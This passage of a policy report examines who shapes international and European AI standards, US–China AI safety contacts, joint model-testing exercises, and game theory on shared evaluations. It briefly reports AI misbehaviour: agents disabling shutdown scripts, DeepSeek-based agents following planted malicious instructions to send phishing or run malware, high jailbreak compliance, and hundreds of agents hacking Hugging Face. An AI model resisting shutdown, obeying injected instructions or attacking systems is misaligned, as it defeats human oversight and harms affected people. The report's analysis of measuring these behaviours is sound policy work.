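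The count also gives every standard equal weight. *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026) singles out ISO/IEC 5259-4, a Chinese-led standard on data quality. A CESI vice president says that EU bodies have adopted it as an important technical reference for checking compliance. That is a success, but such a reference falls well short of a presumption of conformity, and the standard doesn't deal with frontier risks.

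Chairs and the convenors who lead working groups decide when the experts have reached consensus. In November 2024 SC 42's groups had 13 convenors, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). The United States and China had one each, Japan and the United Kingdom had two each, and only the Chinese and South African convenors came from outside rich countries. A year later a Chinese expert had replaced the American who led the group on data. The plenary appoints convenors and decides whether to renew their terms, so a convenor can't ignore the members for long.

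Americans also hold the main posts in SC 42's parent, the joint information technology committee. ANSI runs the committee's secretariat, and ISO (2026) has appointed ANSI's nominee, Laura Lindsay, to chair the committee from 2027 to 2029. A secretariat circulates documents, prepares meetings and can propose that a draft move forward. ISO and IEC require secretariats and chairs to set aside their national point of view, but compliance is easier to check in a vote than in the choice of what to discuss first.

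Editors also gain influence through comments, because they draft the answer to each one. Most commenters then depend on whoever attends the meeting where their comments are settled. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that JTC 21 has put strict time limits on these discussions. An objection probably now has less chance if nobody is there to argue for it. An officer of one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people there followed the work and at most five wrote any of it. The officer was speaking to Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, for *Bias baked in* (2025), its investigation of corporate influence in JTC 21.

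National mirror committees settle their countries' positions before the vote. A company with offices in several European countries can join several of these committees, while a small firm usually joins one. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations to JTC 21, including Ireland's. A head of delegation has to present the position the national committee agreed, but an expert pointed out that a delegate can abstain in a way that encourages others to object, or support a text without much conviction.

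TC260's members have less room to use these powers against the government because the CAC guides the committee. Microsoft's Chinese subsidiary or Alibaba can still influence a definition or a test method by helping to draft it. At INCITS, where the Frontier Model Forum has promoted the frontier project, developers can both draft and vote.

### What holding the pen achieved for ISO/IEC 42001

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 in Europe shows how much influence an editor can have. Janczarski was the standard's editor in both SC 42 and JTC 21. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard to make it the quality management standard for the AI Act. The dispute delayed work on the quality management standard by more than a year.

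The companies lost when the Commission judged the text unsuitable and JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead. The delay still benefited anyone who preferred international standards or wanted the Act's duties to start later. Some interviewees suspected that companies had caused such delays on purpose, but offered no proof.

The international text had also shaped the European debate. ISO and IEC's definition of risk includes risks to an organisation's own objectives. The same expert feared that a company using this definition could balance harm to people's rights against lost profit. The expert said that nobody in SC 42 had challenged the definition until Europeans considered putting it into a standard with legal effect. A first draft may therefore have the most influence over the definitions that everyone takes for granted.

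### Counting the members of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's experts. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own list of 143, mainly by searching LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to the committee or whom other members mentioned.

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
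| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies, and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had one member each, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each and Amazon had two. Huawei was the only Chinese company on the list.

The organisation counted corporations and consultancies together and concluded that business held 55% of the seats. JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire in March 2025. According to the European Commission, the results showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, but the results are on a platform closed to the public.

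Both counts could be roughly right. A consultant might call herself independent, while a campaigner would count her as business because a technology company may be paying her. If the Observatory counted all 24 consultants as non-business, the business share of its list would fall from 55% to 38%.

The Observatory also acknowledged that its list was incomplete. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, and everyone on the list really belonged to the committee, 57 experts were missing, and the business share could be anywhere between 39% and 68%. The Observatory saw no reason to expect bias, which seems optimistic because consultants have more reason than civil servants to advertise committee work on LinkedIn. The questionnaire probably has the opposite bias, since people who care about inclusiveness would have been keener to answer it.

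The membership lists that some national mirror committees publish provide firmer evidence. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry. Industry also held more than half of the seats in France and the United Kingdom, and only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society.

None of these figures measures who decides. One industry member may attend every meeting and write ten pages, while another joins to read the drafts. Multinationals also make the national totals harder to interpret. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, gives the example of an American company whose experts in London, Frankfurt, Singapore and Sydney sit in four foreign delegations. One of the Observatory's anonymous sources watched people from seven countries express very similar opinions, then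 realised that "they all have the same line manager".

### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. The Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU institutions, so the Observatory had to complain about the Commission rather than CEN and CENELEC, which are private. The Observatory wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open the committee's minutes and working papers to the public, and improve the balance of interests. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public should be able to see who writes them.

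The Commission had already said in January 2025 that data protection and copyright prevented wide publication of the member list and minutes. It said anyone interested could join a national standards body and ask to take part (European Commission, 2025), so people would have to join the process to find out who else was in it.

Even members can't easily find out who employs the other experts. The platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and under the committee's code of conduct, participants who use information from meetings must not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it held no official statistics on how many experts came from industry.

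The Commission also argued that the 2024 ruling on free access doesn't cover drafts, agendas or minutes, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal. In the European Ombudsman's letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho regarded this as unsettled because the court had not ruled on documents from the drafting stage. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

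She closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, gave standards a meaningful review before approving them, and was working to bring in more civil society groups. Anjinho still encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions, but these aren't binding, so CEN and CENELEC can keep the list closed.

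One of the Observatory's ideas was to copy the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, but the Commission had a good reason to reject it. Those experts must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the same rule in JTC 21 would exclude every company that sells AI. But the Commission could ask for disclosure without excluding anyone. A reader who knew that a risk definition came from a Microsoft employee could still decide that it was good.

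### What it costs to take part

An expert who gives one day a week to a three-year project spends more than half a working year on it, not counting travel time. National bodies also charge membership fees, which a multinational can easily pay in several countries. Experts generally pay for their own travel and hotels. One non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that just getting access to the documents took nine months, and that some company representatives had been doing standards work for twenty years.

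Non-members can take part for free in one way, by commenting during the public enquiry, which ETUC notes is open to anyone from a CEN or CENELEC country. By then, though, the committee has already chosen the structure and most of the definitions. ANSI's rules forbid undue financial barriers to participation in American committees, but they don't cover participants' salaries.

Small companies have a reason to stay off the committees, since the person who understands the product is usually busy building it. Robert Kilian, Linda Jäck and Dominik Ebel interviewed 23 European AI companies for a 2025 study and reported that smaller firms struggled to take part. The interviews can help explain why some stay away, but the sample is too small to estimate how many do.

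Some groups have little money for standards work, so the EU funds four organisations to represent them. These organisations can join the discussions but cannot vote.

| Organisation | Speaks for | Average EU grant a year, all subjects | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Convenes the group on risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
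| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

The grants total about €4.2 million a year and have to cover everything from toys to machinery. They seem to have bought some influence, since Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for several of the most important AI Act standards, including EN 18286. A head count would not show this. But small firms are businesses too, and may want light requirements as much as large ones do.

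Groups with influence at the European level find it harder to exert it internationally. ANEC and ECOS are not on ISO's list of organisations in liaison with SC 42, although ETUC, Small Business Standards and Consumers International are. Taking part in both the European committee and SC 42 roughly doubles the work, and European experts who can't attend SC 42 may receive a text only after its main choices have been made.

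For poorer countries, membership often doesn't lead to regular attendance. ISO/IEC JTC 1, the parent committee, recorded 25 participating countries at its May 2026 plenary in São Paulo, and only Nigeria and South Africa were African. Peru was the only observer country present, out of about 65 that ANSI's *ISO/IEC Joint Technical Committee (JTC) 1, Information Technology* counts. India has far more AI researchers than most members, but the Bureau of Indian Standards' *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* has "No further response" beside at least three names in the group on foundations, which a count of registrations would still include.

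Online meetings have made attendance cheaper, and ISO lets experienced national bodies share committee posts with newer ones. Australia has funded a two-year programme on technology standards in Southeast Asia. The United States Studies Centre recommends live translation, since the official languages of ISO and IEC are English, French and Russian. These measures make it easier to follow a debate, but a country without a frontier laboratory or testing institute would still have little evidence of its own to contribute.

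Safety researchers have the evidence, but universities and research institutes usually reward published papers rather than committee work. SC 42's liaison list includes the Blockchain & Climate Institute and a society of film and television engineers, but no organisation devoted mainly to frontier AI safety. A researcher can join through a national body, but may be alone among dozens of people who work on ordinary business software.

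Experts have had more influence where officials appointed them directly. The AI Office made Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist who warns of catastrophic risks, one of the chairs of the EU's Code of Practice, and TC260 put Zhou in charge of its AI group. Appointment brings experts in quickly, but it also lets a government choose which ones to include.

### Does China control the committees?

American and European officials have worried for years that China is taking over international standards bodies. China held 21 leadership posts in ISO in 1998 and 373 in 2023, according to the United States Studies Centre, which compiled its figures from two decades of annual reports, archived web pages and institutional data. The posts include secretariats and convenorships on every subject. China participates in 763 ISO committees, up from 465 in 2005.

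The rest of the data makes a takeover look much less likely. OECD members still held 84% of ISO's leadership posts in 2023, and all other countries except China held 4.5%, which leaves China with between 11 and 12%. At IEC, China had 15 secretariats in 2024, against 38 for Germany and 27 for the United States. The Centre also found that China had fewer posts than expected from either its patents or its scientific articles. It acknowledges that Chinese subsidies for patents may exaggerate the gap.

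One accusation is that China votes as a bloc. In some telecommunications bodies, companies vote individually, so a government that could direct its companies would control many votes. Chinese internet users attacked Lenovo as unpatriotic in 2018 because it had not consistently backed a method favoured by Huawei in an earlier vote on 5G. This kind of pressure is less useful under SC 42's rules, because Chinese companies settle their differences in the mirror committee and China then casts one vote.

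If all 49 of SC 42's participating members voted on an enquiry draft and nobody else did, 13 votes against would block it. China would need 12 allies to block a draft. European countries are better placed to do so, because 12 of the 25 participating countries in São Paulo belonged to CEN and they share a strong interest in texts that fit the AI Act. Without published votes, outsiders can't check whether either group votes together.

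The number of experts a country sends can matter more in working groups, which seek consensus instead of voting. Chinese experts made up roughly one in eight of those registered with SC 42 in late 2025. China also sent 29 people to the November 2025 plenary of SC 42's parent committee in Chengdu, where SESEC counted just over 100 delegates, though a host country naturally sends more. Chinese experts gained the leadership of a new group on neuromorphic computing (chips modelled on the brain). But Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom questioned the scope of a committee on brain–computer interfaces, and China had to answer their questions even though it held the chair.

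The other part of the charge, that China floods committees with proposals, is better supported by evidence from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Chinese companies supplied 4% of the yearly contributions to its telecommunications standards in 2002 and 55% in 2021. Participants complained of dozens of low-quality proposals. Some Chinese authorities have paid companies according to how many proposals they submit, so the number of proposals is an even poorer measure of influence.

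ISO and IEC filter proposals more strictly, through the vote on starting each project. At the direction of Congress, NIST commissioned a study in which American companies were asked about Chinese influence. The companies considered the ISO and IEC rules robust as of 2022, and the study found little increase in China's effective influence despite its greater activity. The finding is more credible because these companies compete with Chinese ones and had reason to complain. But it predates most of China's recent gains in AI, which may have increased China's influence since then.

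### Do well-organised countries win?

The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli offered another explanation of national success in *The New Global Rulers* (2011), arguing that companies do well in ISO and IEC if their domestic standards system fits the international one. Germany has one national body, DIN, at the top of an orderly system. DIN hears about proposals early, alerts the affected companies, gets them to agree and sends delegates who argue for a single position. The United States has hundreds of standards organisations that often compete, with ANSI coordinating them loosely. American companies therefore tend to hear about proposals later and speak less consistently.

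Büthe and Mattli surveyed American and European companies and found that Europeans had the advantage in international product standards. Americans did better in accounting, where the United States had one strong standards body and Europe had many. This comparison is the most persuasive part of their argument because it suggests that organisation matters apart from the size of a country's economy.

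The evidence from AI is mixed. European countries hold more leadership posts than their patents would predict, but Japan, South Korea and China hold fewer, although all three have centralised systems. Japan and South Korea do better if the comparison uses scientific articles instead of patents. Leadership posts are also only a rough measure of whose preferences end up in the text, which is what the theory is about.

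The United States is also unusually well organised in this field. The same INCITS committee handles both SC 42 and the main American frontier standard. Because ANSI is SC 42's secretariat, Americans should hear about new proposals there as early as anyone. Early notice gives them time to prepare but doesn't win them support from other countries, and in 2024 they failed to keep four projects they opposed from going to a ballot.

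China looks well organised on data quality and computing, where CESI runs the mirror committee and coordinates proposals. Its system is more divided on frontier safety, where a proposal to SC 42 on loss of control would have to pass from TC260 to the separate mirror committee. If Büthe and Mattli are right, the United States could have the organisational advantage on frontier standards, provided it decides to propose one.

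### Knowledge and interest

The best argument for a large industry role is that companies know how their systems work and will have to apply the standard. The European Commission made both points to the Ombudsman. A committee of lawyers and campaigners might demand a test that no laboratory could run. The argument is stronger for frontier AI because few people outside the developers have trained such a model or seen how it behaves before release.

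But the same companies pay to comply with the standard. An SC 42 expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that lobbying often limited international AI standards to recommendations, because requirements cost industry a lot of money. Hallensleben, JTC 21's chairman and a more neutral witness, also observed that many participants preferred best practice to enforceable requirements. A developer can sincerely believe that a 1% limit on shutdown resistance is impractical and also save millions if the committee agrees.

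Karen Yeung and a co-author, Shaw, propose that the Commission, rather than private committees, write common specifications for digital products that cause serious political disagreement (University of Birmingham, *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*). The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had earlier raised the possibility of avoiding European standards altogether. Either course would make elected institutions more clearly responsible for the result, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications.

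The argument that developers should write standards because they have the expertise is weaker for testing models than for building them. Government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and elsewhere now test frontier models but don't sell them. They depend on developers for access, but they know how to design an evaluation and can tell when a developer exaggerates its difficulty. A national body could nominate someone from one of these institutes to edit a standard on shutdown resistance, and developers could still point out unworkable tests in their comments.

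## What US–China contact on AI safety has produced

American and Chinese officials have met several times since 2024 to discuss AI safety, outside the standards committees where experts from both countries already work together. They have agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They have not announced a test, a threshold or a definition of frontier AI that both countries accept.

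| Meeting | Confirmed by both governments | Reported by one side | Tests, standards or thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | A discussion of AI risks | US complaints about Chinese misuse of AI; Chinese complaints about US restrictions | China mentioned standards in general terms |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Plans for talks on AI | US aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors | None |
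| New York and Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and an incident channel | US claim that both sides will say "super intelligence" | None |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | A discussion of human control over AI | US report of an agreement on military decisions | Beforehand, the US said it expected to exchange testing practices |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official dialogue took place on 14 May 2024, six months after President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their experts should meet. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) describes an exchange of views on each country's approach to AI safety and risk management. Both delegations included agencies with a stake in standards: the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, for the United States, and CAC and MIIT for China. However, the Chinese foreign ministry's department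 for North America led China's delegation. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials.

The meeting produced no joint statement, project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China objected to American export controls on AI chips. It also wanted the United Nations to play the central role, with rules and standards based on "broad consensus". The United States seemed warier of words like "rules" and "standards", and preferred to talk about building a global consensus.

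In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September 2026 talks, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The understanding didn't require them to agree on how to test a model, because each government can decide for itself who may order a nuclear strike. The Geneva channel lapsed when the US administration changed.

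### Three summits in 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers aircraft, beef and soybeans but doesn't mention AI. China's foreign ministry announced on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Trump told Fox News that they had discussed guardrails, but said these were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other".

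Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. He expected talks within four to eight weeks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article in Concordia AI's newsletter. China's official announcement gave no details of what the talks would cover. The talks took about four months to begin.

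Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, during trade consultations. The United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Bessent didn't explain how this would work. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one sentence on AI, at the end, and doesn't mention the proposal. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first AI dialogue, although officials had already held one in Geneva.

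By then Xi had arrived in the United States for a state visit. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts the two leaders' public remarks. Before their meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Justice Department. A few hours later Xi stood next to him and said that people must always keep AI under control.

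Even so, both governments confirmed the notification channel when the visit ended. China's foreign ministry (2026), in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*, lists it alongside a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. The two governments' summaries agree on the substance but use different names for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", while China's list uses "AI" throughout.

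Before the September talks, one analyst quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* expected the two sides to try to settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Neither government announced such a definition. A definition would also have helped standards committees, which need to decide which models their documents cover.

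The clearest official reference to safety evaluations came in a speech Bessent gave in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This was an American expectation, and exchanging practices would not oblige either country to adopt the other's.

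Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account doesn't include this agreement. It would go well beyond the Lima understanding, which concerned only nuclear weapons.

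Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's remarks after the summit mention an exchange of testing methods or a separate session of the dialogue promised for November. On the day of the summit, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. Three days earlier, his Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

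### Who could do the technical work

Treasury and trade officials can agree to exchange testing practices, but they would need a technical body in each country to carry out the exchange. The obvious candidate on the American side is CAISSI (formerly CAISI), which already tests frontier models. It has no role in any official account of the talks.

China has no single equivalent. Its nearest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT, a research institute under MIIT. In a 2025 study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest found that the association's main purpose was to represent China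 in international discussions of AI safety, and that it had few functions at home.

An American official who wanted to compare results on shutdown resistance might therefore find the right scientists through the association, but the association couldn't order DeepSeek or Alibaba to provide a model. CAC has power over companies but isn't a research laboratory. The association has a useful link to standards work through the Shanghai laboratory, whose director, Zhou Bowen, chairs TC260's AI group.

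Other governments already test models together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which does not include China. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

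The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the network's first joint test, a trial, in November 2024. They all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, multilingual ability, and whether it invented facts missing from a text it was given. They mainly wanted to learn what makes joint tests hard to run, rather than to judge whether the model was safe.

In February 2025, Singapore led the second exercise, which tested how well the safeguards of two open-weight models worked in ten languages. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the safeguards. Both people and language models graded the answers. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and so did the automated graders. Uneven grading matters for any standard that relies on software to mark answers,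 as China's GB/T 45654 partly does. The languages included Mandarin and Cantonese, but no institute from mainland China took part.

In July 2025 the network began testing agents. Singapore led work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led work on cyberattacks. The institutes ran tasks from public benchmarks on both open and closed models. Because testing agents was still new, they again concentrated on problems of method rather than ranking the models.

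These exercises are the closest thing to a rehearsal for an international test standard, but they are modest. None set a pass mark, and the first two dealt more with ordinary abilities and harms than with catastrophic ones. They do show that government laboratories can run the same questions on the same model and compare results without first agreeing on regulation. The United States and China have published no bilateral exercise of this kind.

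### What scientists have agreed

Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on more than their governments have, partly because they speak only for themselves. The Singapore Consensus, first published in May 2025, grew out of a conference that April with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Its planning committee included Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, as well as Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark.

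The document sets out research priorities in three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of systems after release. It treats some risk evaluations and risk management standards as subjects on which even competitors can share research, because doing so gives away little commercial advantage. It doesn't specify tests, so researchers in Beijing and California could work on the same listed problems and still produce measurements that can't be compared.

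A smaller group, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has been more specific about what AI systems must not do. Its participants have included Bengio, Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, the group proposed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek to increase its power unduly, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about whether it would cross one of the other lines. The group acknowledged that scientists still needed ways to measure how close a system was to crossing them.

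Standards committees face the same gap. For example, an agent that disables its shutdown script might or might not count as seeking power "unduly". When the group met in Shanghai in July 2025, it called for red lines that others could verify, and verification also depends on measurement.

The Washington think tank Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have also held a long-running dialogue on AI and national security. Its participants have worked on a glossary of AI terms, which is useful preparation for talks between officials who don't yet agree on terminology. Several of the Chinese experts Concordia AI quoted in May also wanted official exchanges on evaluation methods. Their views may inform policy, but they don't speak for the government.

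### Moves apart

CAISI's best-known work on China has been competitive. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Trump's AI Action Plan had required it to examine Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, CAISI could download the models and run them on its own servers without help from China.

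The American models did better on most tests, especially in software engineering and cybersecurity. CAISI also found that, under a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In simulations, some of the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails or ran malware.

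The centre also counted how often models repeated what it considered inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives, and found the DeepSeek models did so four times as often as the American ones. This part of the evaluation could hardly become a shared standard, because China's GB/T 45654 also tests political content, and a developer that changed its model's political answers to please one government might fail the other's test. The results on malicious requests look more promising as a basis for a shared standard, since neither government wants a model that writes malware for criminals.

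Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Eric Hartford, an open-model developer, called the report a political attack and said it contained no evidence of spyware or backdoors. His objection doesn't refute the safety results, because a model can be easy to misuse without containing a backdoor. But Lutnick's comments made it harder to present CAISI as a neutral laboratory. CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and again examined political censorship as well as capabilities.

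On 8 September 2026, less than two weeks before the New York talks, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of copying American models by training on their outputs. They said the Chinese government probably knew. Lim and Kok report that China called the accusation "groundless". Alibaba employs the project leader of SC 42's work on generative AI risks, so American experts may end up drafting safety guidance with a company their government accuses of copying American models.

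China has meanwhile built a separate forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and China launched it a year later with 29 countries. Roytburg notes that none of them is a major Western democracy, and that China presents the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI rather than let a few American companies dominate. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that countries must not use safety measures to deny technology to others.

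Membership of this organisation and of the testing network therefore divides roughly along political lines. The organisation says it emphasises access to AI, while the network works on measurement. A developing country may reasonably want both, but it would have to seek them from different groups of governments.

### What the record contains on evaluation standards

The earliest shared text on testing is probably the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU endorsed at a summit in Britain. It supports "appropriate evaluation metrics" and tools for safety testing, but doesn't define either. Bessent's remark three years later about exchanging best practices is more concrete because it concerns tests before release. But China hasn't publicly confirmed it, and no test, timetable or responsible agency has followed.

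EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements about the incident channel don't specify who would staff it, what would happen after an alert, or which incidents would qualify. In July 2026, for example, some 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face. Officials could argue that this threatened national security or that it was a serious but private matter between two companies.

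Shutdown resistance would be harder still. Suppose an American laboratory finds that its agent disables a shutdown script in three of 1,000 test runs. The laboratory could report this as an early warning, or treat it as an ordinary test result because the agent never left the laboratory. TC260's emergency guidelines would give little help to a Chinese company with the same result. Each country might then expect a warning that the other didn't think it had to send.

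To avoid this, the two sides would need a definition of an incident, a threshold for reporting it and enough agreement on measurement to know when a model had reached the threshold. They have published none of these, and they have not announced any arrangement for one country's testers to examine the other's closed models, or to repeat the other's tests and compare the results.

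## Whether standards work can help rival states agree on safety evaluations

Treaties on frontier AI would require rival governments to agree to a lot at once. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement in which the United States and China would lead other countries in capping the size of training runs and limiting some AI research. It would rely heavily on verification because the parties don't trust each other. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines an international agency modelled on the IAEA, which inspects nuclear plants, and a pact that would deny advanced chips to countries outside the scheme. Belfield thinks building such institutions may take years or decades.

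A technical committee asks for much less, since it costs little to run, its meetings rarely make the news, and a government that dislikes the result can usually ignore it. Supporters of standards work therefore claim that rivals can agree on how to measure a danger before they agree on what to do about it. In the shutdown example, American and Chinese experts would agree on how to define and count interference, and leave the tolerable failure rate to later talks or to each government.

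James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, made a similar case at a Brookings event in October. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he rejected arms control as a framework for now, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such talks, and suggested standards, principles and guidelines instead. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said at the same event that technical exchanges on loss of control could improve safety without binding either side. Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) calls his approach "AI safety in parallel".

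Brookings expects even less. It recommends that the two governments' experts regularly exchange testing protocols, but not that they aim for shared norms. A standard requires more than that, because two countries could exchange protocols for years and still use different ones.

The case for standards assumes that both governments take the danger seriously enough to want an accurate measurement. According to a commentary from CISS, Tsinghua University's security studies centre, the two countries are starting to converge on the importance of AI safety, so this assumption looks reasonable. The case also assumes that experts can keep measurement separate from decisions about how to act on the results, which is harder if everyone expects a bad score to trigger a restriction. They must be able to describe a useful test without revealing weapons knowledge or what their own models can do. Someone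 with authority must also use the results while the test is still valid.

### When a shared test is enough

Game theorists compare situations like these with payoff tables, which list what each side gets from every combination of choices. Suppose American laboratories prefer protocol A for the shutdown test and Chinese laboratories prefer protocol B. Both countries would gain from using the same protocol, because each could then interpret the other's results. In each cell, the first number is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one.

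| | China uses A | China uses B |
|---|---|---|
| US uses A | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| US uses B | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

If both countries use A, China's payoff is 2. China would prefer that both used B, but switching alone would cut its payoff to 1, so it stays with A. The same reasoning would keep the United States on B if both had started there. This is a coordination game, so neither country needs inspectors to make the other keep to a shared choice. They only have to agree on one, and a committee can help by combining A's scenarios with B's scoring rule.

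A race to build more capable models is closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. An agreed shutdown test doesn't change any of these payoffs.

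It could still help if it exposed cheating early enough for the other country to respond. Suppose both promise to hold back and one secretly races. With probability *q*, the other finds out and starts racing too, which cuts the cheater's payoff from 4 to 2. Cheating is then worth 4 − 2*q* on average, which is less than the payoff of 3 for keeping the promise only if *q* is above one half. If racing alone were worth 6 instead of 4, *q* would have to be above three-quarters.

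Even a high chance of detection doesn't guarantee restraint, because a country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) likewise argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained.

A test protocol provides only part of that confidence, since laboratories can test only the models they receive. If a test catches 90% of dangerous models, but a secretly trained model has only a 40% chance of reaching a tester, then *q* is 36%, which is too low in both examples. A developer could also submit a weaker model than the one it uses. MIRI, an American institute that favours strict international limits on AI, describes techniques that could detect this in its *Summary* (2026), but warns that today's AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-funded government.

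In *International "Standards" and International Governance* (2001), the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal applied the distinction between coordination problems and prisoner's dilemmas to standards. Standards that solve coordination problems need little enforcement, so private committees can often manage them. A prisoner's dilemma requires monitoring and enforcement, which usually require governments, but a standard can still help by defining what counts as a breach.

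Most subjects in frontier safety involve some of each problem.

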